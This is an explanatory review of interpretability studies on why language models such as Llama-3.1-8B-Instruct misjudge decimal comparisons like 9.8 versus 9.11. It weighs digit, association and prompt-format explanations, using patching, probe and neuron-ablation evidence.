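The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with about 4 billion to 32 billion weights. All did worse when the quantities were close. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, was right 100% of the time when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% of the time when they were within a factor of about 1.6.

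Sasaki and colleagues next tried to predict how strongly this model preferred one answer. For close comparisons of metric lengths, a simple regression based only on which numeral and which unit were larger explained 76% of the variation. A regression based on the two lengths converted to a common scale explained only 4%. More flexible prediction methods narrowed the gap to 74% against 36%, so the regression's simplicity accounts for only part of the difference.

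For the causal test, which used a form of patching, the researchers trained a procedure to find one part of the model's activity that represents the difference between the numerals and another that represents the difference between the units. They then copied the first part from one question and the second from another. If the model uses these two differences, its new answer should be the one they jointly imply, and it was in 89.1% of cases. When the researchers instead looked for the two quantities on a common scale, the figure was 80.8%. Copying along random directions gave roughly the 50% expected by chance.

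The advantage of separate cues is consistent across the models, but the common-scale result is also far above chance. The models may therefore do some conversion too, and Sasaki and colleagues do not rule out exact computation.

Comparing 9.8 with 9.11 is a close parallel. The 9s tie, which leaves eight tenths against eleven hundredths, and the larger numeral again goes with the smaller unit. But the units in a decimal are never written out, so the model has to work them out from the position of the digits. If it fails, it is left with only the misleading cue, the size of the numerals. The study did not test this analogy. Every numeral in its main experiments had exactly three digits after the point, which excludes pairs like 9.8 and 9.11.

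The study also contains evidence against the strict form of the digit explanation. When the researchers replaced the numerical difference with two written cues, the numerals' first digits and their number of digits, these cues explained at most 19% of the variation for close comparisons, compared with 75% for the numerical cues. The models apparently compared parts of each quantity separately, but they treated the numerals as more than strings of digits.

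### Circuits for "greater than"

A *circuit* is a set of components in a model that together perform a task. Researchers have traced circuits for comparing whole numbers, starting with GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the original work, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien published in 2023. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. They found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

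Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the analysis with a newer relative of the sparse autoencoder that follows features across layers. It found features that favor large numbers, including one that responded to prices, percentages and measurements as well as years. But other features looked less like a general comparison. One affected the answer only when the starting year ended in 11, and another favored small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The most influential feature for one of the correct answers mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which may explain some of these irregularities.

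Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked whether different models use the same circuit. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and all six scored at least 98%. They then copied activity from runs where the right answer was yes into runs with the two numbers swapped. In every model, copying this activity at the start of each number noticeably changed the answer scores. That position holds only the first digit in the Qwen models, but a token with several digits in Llama 3.

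The models differed in what happened next. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one attention head in layer 24 restored 37% of the difference between the scores for yes and no, and copying the output of another head in that layer restored 20%. The other Qwen models had similar circuits. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the answer was already readable before the most influential head, and no small group of heads stood out. A circuit found in Qwen is therefore weak evidence about how Llama works, and Llama is the family in which researchers have studied the 9.11 error most closely.

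These studies show that models can have working circuits for comparing whole numbers and that the leading digits matter, but none of them covers decimals. 9.8 and 9.11 have the same leading digit, so the comparison depends on place value after the decimal point. If a model applied its whole-number circuit to 8 and 11, it would correctly find that 11 is larger and wrongly conclude that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

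### Errors on numbers that resemble no date or verse

The two explanations make different predictions about decimals that don't resemble dates, Bible verses or software versions. In the pair 9.8 and 9.347, the second number can't be a date or a verse, because no month has 347 days and the longest chapter in the Bible, Psalm 119, has 176 verses. Neither 412.8 nor 412.11 can be a verse, because no book of the Bible has 412 chapters. Software versions are harder to exclude, but a version 412.11 would at least be unusual.

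If the model compares the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should still wrongly choose 9.347 and 412.11 as the larger numbers in their pairs, although neither could be a Bible verse, and switching off neurons for Bible verses should not help. The association explanation gives no reason to expect errors on such pairs, unless the relevant neurons respond to almost any two numerals separated by a point. Transluce's questions cannot distinguish the two explanations, because every number in them could be a verse.

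Sandoval tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five pairs of decimals, and the results don't fully fit either explanation. Comparing the endings as whole numbers would give the wrong answer for all five. In one prompt layout, the model made this error on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11. But in both layouts tested, it was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. The right answer on 7.85 counts against the digit explanation, because 85 is much larger than 9. It is weaker evidence against the date and verse explanation, because 7.85 cannot be a date, although Numbers 7:85 is a real verse. The right answers on 8.12 and 3.25 count against both explanations, since each number could be a date or a verse and each has the larger ending. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that neither kind of misreading determines the model's answer every time.

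## The case that the prompt's format diverts the comparison

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can correctly say which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger when the question ends with the word "Answer:". Sandoval found that the same model chooses 9.11 when only the text around the question changes, either to a chat layout or to "Q:" and "A:" labels. The format explanation is based on this result. It accounts for when the error appears but not for why the model chooses 9.11, so the digit or association explanation could also be true. Sandoval calls Levy and Geva's digit account compelling.

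### One question in three layouts

| Layout | Prompt | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" inside the markers for a user's turn, then a marker that opens the model's turn | 95% |
| Question and answer | "Q: Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", then "A:" on a new line | 100% |
| Simple | "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:" | 0% |

Each rate comes from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token. These runs repeat the same calculation and should all give the same answer, so 1,000 of them provide little more evidence than one.

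This also makes the 95% hard to explain. Rounding differences on a graphics card can occasionally change the result of a near tie, but elsewhere in the paper the chat layout fails 100% of the time. An appendix also lists error rates of 95%, 85%, 25% and 5% for other models, but Sandoval ran each of them ten times, and ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

A more serious conflict is that Sandoval reports a 100% success rate for the question-and-answer prompt in one appendix, but reports that it fails every time in the main text and a later list of exact templates. One version must be a mistake. In both, the chat layout fails and a plainer layout succeeds, so the basic finding that layout can change the answer still holds. It is less clear which part of the layout matters.

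The chat layout may fail partly because it lets the model begin its reply differently. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick random numbers, warns against comparing ordinary chat prompts with prompts that force an immediate answer, because in a chat the model can open its reply with any text. The study therefore added a chat condition in which the reply already began with "Answer: ". Sandoval did not include this condition, so this explanation remains possible.

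### Copying attention from the working prompt

Sandoval first used the logit lens to find the layer at which the model's predictions for the two layouts diverge. At layer 25, the top prediction for the simple prompt was "9" (22.2% in the text, 58.5% in a figure). For the question-and-answer prompt it was "both", at 36.5%, while "9" had 0.3%. This result shows only that the model was about to write a number. Sandoval interprets the "9" as the start of the correct answer, but the wrong answer, 9.11, also starts with "9".

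The patching experiments, which copied activity from the simple prompt into the question-and-answer prompt, are more informative. Copying a layer's whole output produced gibberish, such as "://" or "php" repeated over and over.

Sandoval then copied only a layer's attention output and let that layer's MLP process it as usual. At layer 10, this made the model correctly answer 9.8 in all 1,000 runs. At layers 6 to 9, the answer stayed wrong or became ambiguous, and at layers 11 to 28 it stayed wrong. Copying only the MLP output at layer 10 did not help. Copying layer 10's attention output from the failing prompt into the simple one made the model choose 9.11 every time. If these results hold up, layer 10's attention can both remove the error and cause it.

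These experiments do not show how layer 10's attention differs between the failing layouts and the working one. One idea was that layout tokens, such as turn markers, draw attention away from the numbers. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of the layer's attention output in the failing layouts and 59.4% in the working one. But when Sandoval varied this share between 40% and 60%, the model still made the error.

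The paper is also unclear about what was copied. The main text describes copying attention output, which is the information the heads move. An appendix describes replacing attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones. Sandoval reports that the answer became correct only after replacing at least 60% of this pattern of weights. A replication would have to test both procedures.

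The gibberish may come from misaligned positions. Sandoval matched positions by counting from the start of each prompt, but the extra "Q:" shifts every later word by about two tokens, so activity from one word ended up on another. This could garble the output even if the model represented the question the same way in both layouts.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* avoids this problem because its paired prompts differ only in the numbers. Its results also suggest another interpretation of the repair. The researchers copied activity from a comparison of 60 and 10 into a comparison of 3 and 10. When this changed the answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 3, not 60, so the copied activity apparently represented "the first number is larger".

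Both of Sandoval's prompts name 9.8 first, so the copied attention might also have carried a finished verdict that the first number was larger. The copy would then have corrected the answer without correcting the comparison. Layer 10 is early for such a verdict, which the Qwen model reached about halfway through its layers, but a researcher could check by copying attention from a working prompt that names 9.11 first and 9.8 second. If the failing prompt still produced 9.11, its own second number, the copy probably carried the answer's position.

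### The claim about even-numbered heads

Sandoval next tested which of layer 10's 32 attention heads are needed for the repair. Copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads reportedly corrected the answer every time. Copying seven or fewer never did, and neither did copying any number of odd-numbered heads. Sandoval concludes that even heads handle numerical comparison while odd heads serve other functions, and that transformers in general may be organized this way.

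The paper is inconsistent on this point. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, and no smaller group has even partial success. A table lists a success rate of 0% for a single head, but a figure shows 100% for every even-numbered head used alone. Attention differs most between the layouts in head 27, which is odd-numbered.

The reported amount of testing is also doubtful. Sandoval describes trying every combination of heads within the even group and within the odd group, 50 times each. That comes to 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. The paper reports a total computing time of four to five hours, which would require more than 360 runs per second.

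Sandoval explains the threshold of eight heads by saying that a correct comparison needs five numerical SAE features and that each even head contributes to two or three of them. This does not produce the reported threshold, at least if one contributing head is enough to activate a feature. If every set of eight heads activates all five features, then at most seven of the 16 heads can lack any given feature. A set of seven could then fail only if it consisted of exactly the heads that lack one of the features. At most five sets of seven could therefore fail, one for each feature, but Sandoval reports that all 11,440 possible sets do.

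There is also a general reason to doubt that even and odd numbers matter. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that reordering attention heads leaves a layer's output unchanged, because the layer adds up their contributions:

attention output = h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₃₁

A head's number is therefore only a label. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share some weights, but swapping two neighbors within a group still changes nothing. There is no obvious reason why training would give even-numbered heads a different job. If 16 heads at random positions did the comparison, the chance of their being exactly the even-numbered ones would be about 1 in 600 million. A mistake in the code that selects the heads seems more likely.

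No one appears to have replicated the result. The paper's links to its saved activations and online demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a short summary from Sandoval's university, adds two claims that the paper does not support, a 60% improvement in accuracy and no effect on overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced, and Sandoval did not test overall performance.

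### Eight suspected neurons

Sandoval also tried Transluce's approach of looking for neurons that lead the model astray. After running Transluce's tool on the simple and chat prompts, Sandoval scored the neurons in layers 7 to 15 on the last token of the prompt:

score = activation in the failing layout − activation in the working layout

The eight neurons with the highest scores became the "hijacker" circuit. They were almost inactive on an unrelated question, "Who is Nicholas Carlini?"

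In the first test, Sandoval set all eight activations to the same value, from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.25. The model answered 20 times at each of the 21 values, and Sandoval counted the wrong answers and the incoherent ones. Eight random neurons from the same layers served as a comparison. The results appear only in a graph, without stated rates. Sandoval's conclusion implies that no setting removed the error without other damage.

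The second test used steering vectors. For each neuron, Sandoval calculated

new activation = failing activation + α × (working activation − failing activation)

with α between 0 and 10. At α = 1, the neuron has the same activation as in the working layout, and larger values push it further in that direction. The success rate was 0%. Most of the neurons had almost the same activation in both layouts. The most active neuron listed measured 1.80 in the chat layout and 1.68 in the simple one.

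Sandoval calls this "irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons behind the error are also necessary for correct comparisons, so suppressing them would damage those too. The main support comes from SAE features. Of the 20 features Sandoval examined for each layout, 16 were shared at layer 10 but only two at layer 7. Some shared features were more active in the failing layout, including one with an activation of 15.1 there and 9.8 in the working layout.

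This is weak evidence, because both prompts contain the same question, so many of the same features would be active whatever caused the error. The labels are also unreliable. Sandoval describes feature 25523 at layer 10 as a detector of the question-and-answer layout, but lists the same feature number among the numerical features at layer 13, with about the same increase in activation.

Sandoval does not report whether the model begins to fail on the simple prompt when the eight neurons are switched off. Without that test, the paper does not show that the neurons are necessary for correct comparisons. The nearly equal activations suggest that these neurons have little to do with the difference between the layouts.

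The experiment also gives little evidence about Bible verses. Sandoval chose neurons that differed between layouts, whatever their topic, and tested eight of them on one question. Transluce chose many more neurons, by topic, and tested them on many more questions, so the failure of Sandoval's experiment does not contradict the success of Transluce's.

### The repair on other pairs of numbers

Sandoval says the repair generalized to four of the five number pairs tested (80%), but the model already answered three of those four correctly in both layouts. Of the two pairs with the error, the repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 and failed on 10.9 and 10.11.

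Sandoval suggests that two-digit numbers are split into tokens differently, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because Llama 3 models have a single token for 10, as they do for 9. A simpler explanation is that the model's answer about 10.9 and 10.11 was unclear even in the simple layout, so there may have been no correct run to copy from.

The repair always depends on a run from a prompt that the model answers correctly. Anyone who has such a prompt can just use its answer, so the method is useful mainly for finding where the model's processing of the layouts diverges. Even the effect of layout is clear for only one of the five pairs.

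### Other evidence that layout matters

When the error became famous in 2024, Chen quoted Wu Yiquan, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, as saying that any change in a prompt can significantly affect the result. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) gives an example in which Claude compared 9.11 and 9.9 correctly when asked normally, but incorrectly when the prompt told it to give the answer before the reasoning. This is a single example, and the instruction also kept the model from reasoning before it answered.

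A prompt's format also affects accuracy on other tasks. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that putting questions into a model's own chat template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a lot. In *1,729 vs. १७२९* (2026), Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues gave large models arithmetic problems written in less common numerals, such as Devanagari or Thai. Accuracy improved substantially when they kept the numbers the same but translated the word for the operation from English into a language that uses those numerals.

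In Sasaki and colleagues' comparisons of lengths and weights, overall accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, but close quantities were the hardest to compare with every wording.

An example in the prompt can have a much larger effect. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes a test where the prompt included one solved comparison before the real question. Llama-2-7B chose by position instead of comparing the numbers. It always chose the second number when the example's correct answer came second, and always chose the first when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. Sandoval's failing prompt does not produce a fixed preference for one position, since the model given that prompt correctly chose the first number for 8.7 and 8.12 and the second for 7.85 and 7.9.

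The same study also suggests that "Q:" and "A:" do not generally prevent a model from comparing numbers. It used this layout for its open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reports in a footnote that models compared two numbers written in the same notation with 100% accuracy. But the numbers were random and had at least two digits before any decimal point, so few pairs, if any, would have resembled 9.8 and 9.11.

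## Does the model hold the right comparison when it answers wrongly?

The three explanations differ on whether the model has made the correct comparison just before it writes 9.11. If neurons for Bible verses or dates interfere with the comparison, there should be a correct comparison for them to interfere with. In the simplest version of the digit explanation, the model can arrive at 9.11 without a correct comparison, because it compares 11 with 8. Under the format explanation, the model makes the right comparison in some layouts, but may or may not make it in the layouts where it answers wrongly.

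Transluce's experiment suggests that the model may hold the right comparison even when it answers wrongly. Setting neurons to zero adds no information about the two decimals, so when the answers improved, the rest of the model must already have favored the right number. But it may have favored that number for a poor reason, such as its having fewer digits. Finding out requires looking for the comparison itself inside the model.

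### Reading a comparison that the model gets wrong

The closest study is *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, by Yuchi, Du and Eisner. Their questions mix two notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and rewrote one number of each pair in scientific notation. They trained the probes on 8,000 of these pairs and tested them on 1,600. In a second version of the data, each number also has up to four decimal digits.

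The first kind of probe is a regression that estimates a number's size from the residual stream at its last token. It predicts the number's base-2 logarithm, which is 9.15 for 570 and 9.18 for 580. In Mistral-7B, its typical error was about 2.3% of the number's value, which is enough to distinguish 570 from 800 but not from 580, which is 1.8% larger. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the regression's estimates was no better than guessing.

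The second kind is a classifier that reads the residual stream at the end of the question, h, and estimates the probability that the first number, a, is larger than the second, b:

P(a > b) = σ(w · h + c)

Here w is a list of learned weights, c is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The classifier did better than the regression on close numbers, and much better in four of the seven open models. Yuchi and colleagues infer that those four models probably compare the numbers internally.

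The table shows how often the models' written answers and the classifiers were right. The last two columns give the accuracy of the written answers after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task.

| Model | Written answers | Classifier probe | Written answers, fine-tuned | Written answers, fine-tuned with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
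| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 96.44% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 95.62% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| Average | 57.33% | 96.44% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

Most of the open models barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, while every probe was right more than 93% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94.19% of the questions correctly, but its weights are private, so it is unknown whether it also holds the correct comparison when it answers wrongly.

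### What the wrong answers looked like

Llama-2-7B chose by position, following the solved example in the prompt. Mistral-7B also almost always named the second number. Swapping the two numbers in the example also shifted the answers of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though less strongly. The paper is inconsistent about which position held the right answer in the original example, but the swap clearly had an effect.

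This is a habit of choosing by position, with no sign of an association with verses, dates or any other topic. So a model can write a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one, even when no irrelevant concept is involved. Five solved examples with the right answer in alternating positions removed the habit in most of the models. Even then, on numbers within about 7% of each other, the small models were at chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75% to 85% of the time.

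A habit of choosing by position could also affect the results of Transluce's test, where it would produce a score of 50%, close to Llama's 55%. Llama can't always choose by position, since it was always right when both decimals had one digit after the point. But it might do so when a comparison is hard. Comparing its accuracy with the larger number first and with the larger number second would reveal this.

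### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on the 8,000 training pairs raised the average accuracy of the written answers from 57.33% to 91.61%. The researchers then repeated it with an extra term in the training objective:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The extra term rewards the model for making the comparison easier for the probe to read. It raised the average to 94.83%, which is 3.22 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gain as an improvement over the base models.

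Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not support this, because its accuracy fell from 96.44% to 95.81% with the extra term. That is about ten more errors in 1,600 questions, which could easily be chance. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough for this model, so it may be an alternative to suppressing neurons.

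Part of the 40-point gap between the probe and the original model's written answers reflects a difference in training. The probe learned from 8,000 pairs, while the original model was given one example. Fine-tuning Llama on the same pairs made its written answers slightly more accurate than the probe's. Still, the probe has only about 4,100 weights and doesn't change the model, so the model's activity must already have contained most of the information the probe used.

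### How much a probe can prove

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, which may be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this by training models on data in which a linguistic feature did not help with the task. Probes found the feature about as well in these models as in models trained on ordinary data. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate whether their models use the comparison when answering.

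The probe may also compute the comparison itself, even if the model has not compared the numbers. Suppose the model's activity at the end of the question encodes the first number, 9.18, and the second, 9.15, along separate directions. A classifier with a weight of +1 on the first and −1 on the second gets 0.03, and because this is positive, it correctly classifies the first number as larger.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found nearly this situation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A linear probe can read the right answer at that position, but the model compares the numbers afterwards, mainly with 12 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15. If those neurons failed, the model would answer wrongly, while the probe would still read the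 right answer from the earlier activity.

Researchers have tried to rule out this problem in related tasks. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained probes to predict random numbers unrelated to the question, and these probes did consistently worse than probes for the real numbers. This shows that the probes for real numbers are not merely memorizing, but a probe could still be comparing two real values itself.

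In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition in a small Gemma model. Their probes recovered the first digit of the right sum more than 90% of the time on a set of questions that the model had answered wrongly about half the time. The probes could read the numbers being added by layer 5 but could read the sum only in much later layers, so they were probably not doing the addition themselves. This check would be less convincing for a comparison, which needs only a subtraction that a probe might do itself.

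Yuchi and colleagues don't report how often the probe is right when the model is wrong, but their totals set a lower limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave about 719 wrong answers to the 1,600 test questions, and its probe made about 83 errors. Even if all 83 fell on questions that the model also got wrong, the probe was right on the other 636, or 88%. However, only the prompt for the written answers included a solved example. The probe could therefore read the right comparison when the model processed the same numbers, but not necessarily in the run that produced the wrong answer.

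*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) avoided this difficulty by training and testing a probe only on prompts that the model answered wrongly. The models had to recall a word from earlier in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe found the right word 74% of the time, against 2% by chance.

But a model that answers wrongly does not always hold the right answer internally. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a probe on at least one layer found the right result for 94.4% of the division problems that the model got wrong, but for only 26.3% of the multiplication problems it got wrong. So the finding for mixed notation may not hold for decimals.

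### A hidden right answer without interference

Even if the model holds the right comparison, something other than interference could keep the model from using it in its answer. Two studies of counting illustrate the difference between interference and other causes.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes what looks like interference. Llama-3.2-1B always answers 8 when asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten, although probes recover the count almost perfectly. The MLP in layer 14 of 16 changes the highest-scoring number from 12 to 8, and switching that MLP off changes the wrong answer. However, each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have detected the prompt's length instead of the count. This weakens the evidence that the model holds the right count.

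Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found a similar gap with no competing signal. A token's logit is high when the final residual stream points in the direction the model has learned for that token. Qwen3-8B represents the count, but along a direction almost perpendicular to those for the digits, so a change in the count barely affects the digits' logits.

Another possibility, which Yuchi and colleagues offer as speculation about their own task, is that the comparison forms too late. Across seven models, better probe accuracy in the first three layers correlated with better written answers, and the most accurate probes read much later layers. Their results fit interference, a poor connection to the output and a comparison that forms too late about equally well.

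### Why 100% and 55% can both be right

None of these probes compared 9.8 with 9.11. Yuchi and colleagues report 100% accuracy for numbers in the same notation, compared with Transluce's 55%, probably because the two used different numbers. The random data that Yuchi and colleagues used for mixed notation would rarely include pairs like Transluce's, which have the same whole-number part.

The shortest whole numbers in that data have two digits. Two random two-digit numbers match once in 90 pairs, and longer ones match far less often. Only two or three of 1,600 test pairs would share a whole number, and fewer still would have the misleading endings. If the same-notation test used pairs like these, a model could get every misleading pair wrong and still score about 99.8%.

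The 100% figure does not hold for all whole numbers either. Llama 3 8B made mistakes on Levy and Geva's pairs, which differ in only one digit, and random pairs are rarely that similar.

Transluce's pairs would also be hard for the probes. 9.8 is about 7.6% larger than 9.11, well inside the 15% range where comparing the regression's estimates failed. At least three quarters of Transluce's pairs fall within that range, including every pair whose whole-number part is 6 or more. The classifiers might do better, but their accuracy also fell when numbers were close.

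### An experiment on the decimals themselves

To find out whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct holds the right comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, researchers would first need suitable pairs of numbers for training a probe. The true values and the whole-number reading should agree on each pair, as they do for 9.3 and 9.8, or 9.80 and 9.11. The set should also balance length, with the longer number larger in some pairs (9.8 and 9.85) and smaller in others (9.8 and 9.05), so that a probe could not succeed by reading length, as it could on Transluce's pairs.

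The researchers would then test the probe on 9.8 and 9.11, where the two readings give different answers. If it chose 9.8, the model's activity would contain a comparison by value. If it chose 9.11, the result would be less conclusive, because both comparisons might be present and the probe might have learned the more prominent one.

The test should probe the same run in which the model gives its wrong answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, requires this, and also requires that the probe's output reverse when the evidence does and that control probes stay at chance. Sandoval's working and failing layouts would supply matched runs. If the probe could read the right comparison only in the working layout, the failing layout would be preventing the model from making the comparison, not just from reporting it.

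Next, the researchers would have to change the comparison and see whether the answer changes too. They could remove the comparison from the model's activity, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does, or replace it with the opposite result from another run. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the activity along a single direction in layer 15 was enough to control which number the model named.

The last step would be to repeat the probe with the Bible-verse neurons switched off. If the probe can read the right comparison with the neurons on or off, and only the answer changes, the neurons interfere after the model has compared the numbers. If the probe can read it only with the neurons off, they disrupt the comparison itself. If the probe can't read it in either case but the answers still improve, the improvement probably has another source, such as a preference for the shorter number.

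## Does the accuracy gain show that the named associations are to blame?

When Transluce switched off neurons labeled with Bible verses, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%, so those neurons contributed to the errors on Transluce's questions. The gain alone does not show that the model was reading 9.8 and 9.11 as verses. The labels would also have to describe what the neurons were doing on these questions, and the higher score would have to come from better comparisons.

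### Transluce's own caveats

Meng and colleagues raised three other possibilities. Too many active concepts may add noise, so that removing some of them helps regardless of what they are about. The neurons may have functions other than responding to Bible verses. Or the researchers may have overfitted their choice of neurons to the examples they used to find them.

Random neurons are a weak test of the noise idea because most of them probably do little on a question about decimals. The climbing neurons are a better comparison because they were active on the question and still did not matter.

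A rough calculation also counts against noise. Suppose the model's preference for the right number is a constant, s, plus random noise with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. Then

accuracy = Φ(s/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to s/σ ≈ 0.13, and 76% to s/σ ≈ 0.71. If switching off the neurons changed only the noise, it must have reduced σ by a factor of about 5.6, so these 500 neurons would have been responsible for about 97% of the variance. That is hard to reconcile with noise from many different concepts. A consistent push towards the wrong answer is more plausible.

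Overfitting to a single pair of numbers is also unlikely, since the test covered 320 pairs. The researchers also could not have reached 76% just by trying a handful of topics and keeping the best one, because random groups of neurons changed the score by at most two points. But all 320 pairs have the same form, so the neurons may matter only for that form.

The possibility that the neurons have several functions is the hardest to dismiss. Choi and colleagues report that some "bible" neurons are active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest this may be due to *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Sandoval suggested something similar to explain why changing eight neurons did not fix the error, though the evidence was weak.

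### A preference for the shorter number

In all of Transluce's questions, the larger number is the one with one digit after the decimal point. A model that ignored the values and named the shorter number 76% of the time would therefore score 76%, the same score Llama got with the Bible-verse neurons switched off.

Pairs such as 9.1 and 9.11 would reveal this model's flaw, because the longer number is larger. The table compares this model with two other imaginary models that also score 76% on Transluce's kind of question. The percentages follow from the models' descriptions and are not measurements.

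| How the model answers | Pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 | Pairs like 9.1 and 9.11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the shorter number 76% of the time | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| Picks the larger number 76% of the time on any pair | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Compares by value 76% of the time and otherwise orders the numbers like verses | 76% | 100% | 88% |

The last model scores 100% on the second kind of pair because verse 11 comes after verse 1, so its mistaken reading gives the right answer. If Transluce's account is correct, Llama should do well on these pairs before and after the intervention. If the intervention only made Llama favor shorter numbers, its accuracy on these pairs should fall.

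A test of the same size would be easy to build. Each pair would compare a number that has one decimal digit, from 1 to 4, with the same number extended by a second digit from 1 to 4, such as 9.1 with 9.11 or 9.2 with 9.23. That gives 16 pairs for each whole number, or 320 for the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Apparently no one has published results for such pairs with the Bible-verse neurons switched off.

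The intervention could plausibly raise accuracy on some pairs without making the model better at comparing decimals. Two-digit numbers are common after the colon in Bible references, so neurons that respond to verses might raise the logit for "11" regardless of the other number. Switching them off would then help on 9.8 and 9.11, where "11" is wrong, and hurt on 9.1 and 9.11, where it is right.

Models sometimes choose without regard to the values. Some models in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* almost always chose the number in the same position. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on which of two entities ranks higher on a numerical attribute. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the right entity was in the position it favored. For most small and medium-sized models, the order of the entities affected the answer more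 than the model's own knowledge of the numbers did. Transluce's test asks each question in both orders, which controls for a preference for one position but not for a preference for longer or shorter numbers.

In all five of Sandoval's pairs, too, the shorter number is larger, as with 7.85 and 7.9, so a model that always chose the shorter number would get every pair right.

The unmodified Llama does not rely on length alone. It was always right when both numbers had one digit after the decimal point, where length gives no clue. Asking those questions again with the neurons turned off would show whether the model can still answer them correctly.

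### How far to trust a neuron's label

Transluce chose the neurons by their labels, which mainly describe the text on which each neuron is most active. Choi and colleagues caution that neurons with high attribution often have activations below their top range, and that the labels may not describe the text that produces these lower activations. This caution applies to the Bible-verse neurons because they were first identified through attribution.

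The labels' average quality score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the labels are least reliable around the depth where Sandoval's repair worked.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that a neuron's label can score well and still be wrong. They tested a random 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8 from an earlier set that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test words and phrases that fit their labels, and only half of the text on which they were active fit the labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

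Scoring a label on a few excerpts can easily miss such errors. Suppose a neuron labeled "Bible verses" is also moderately active on decimals, and 1% of excerpts contain a decimal. The excerpts with the highest activations would all be biblical. The chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains a decimal is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

so the scoring would usually miss the neuron's response to decimals. The 1% is only an illustration, but Transluce's scoring also used just five random excerpts per neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues for judging labels by their correlation with activations across all inputs for this sort of reason.

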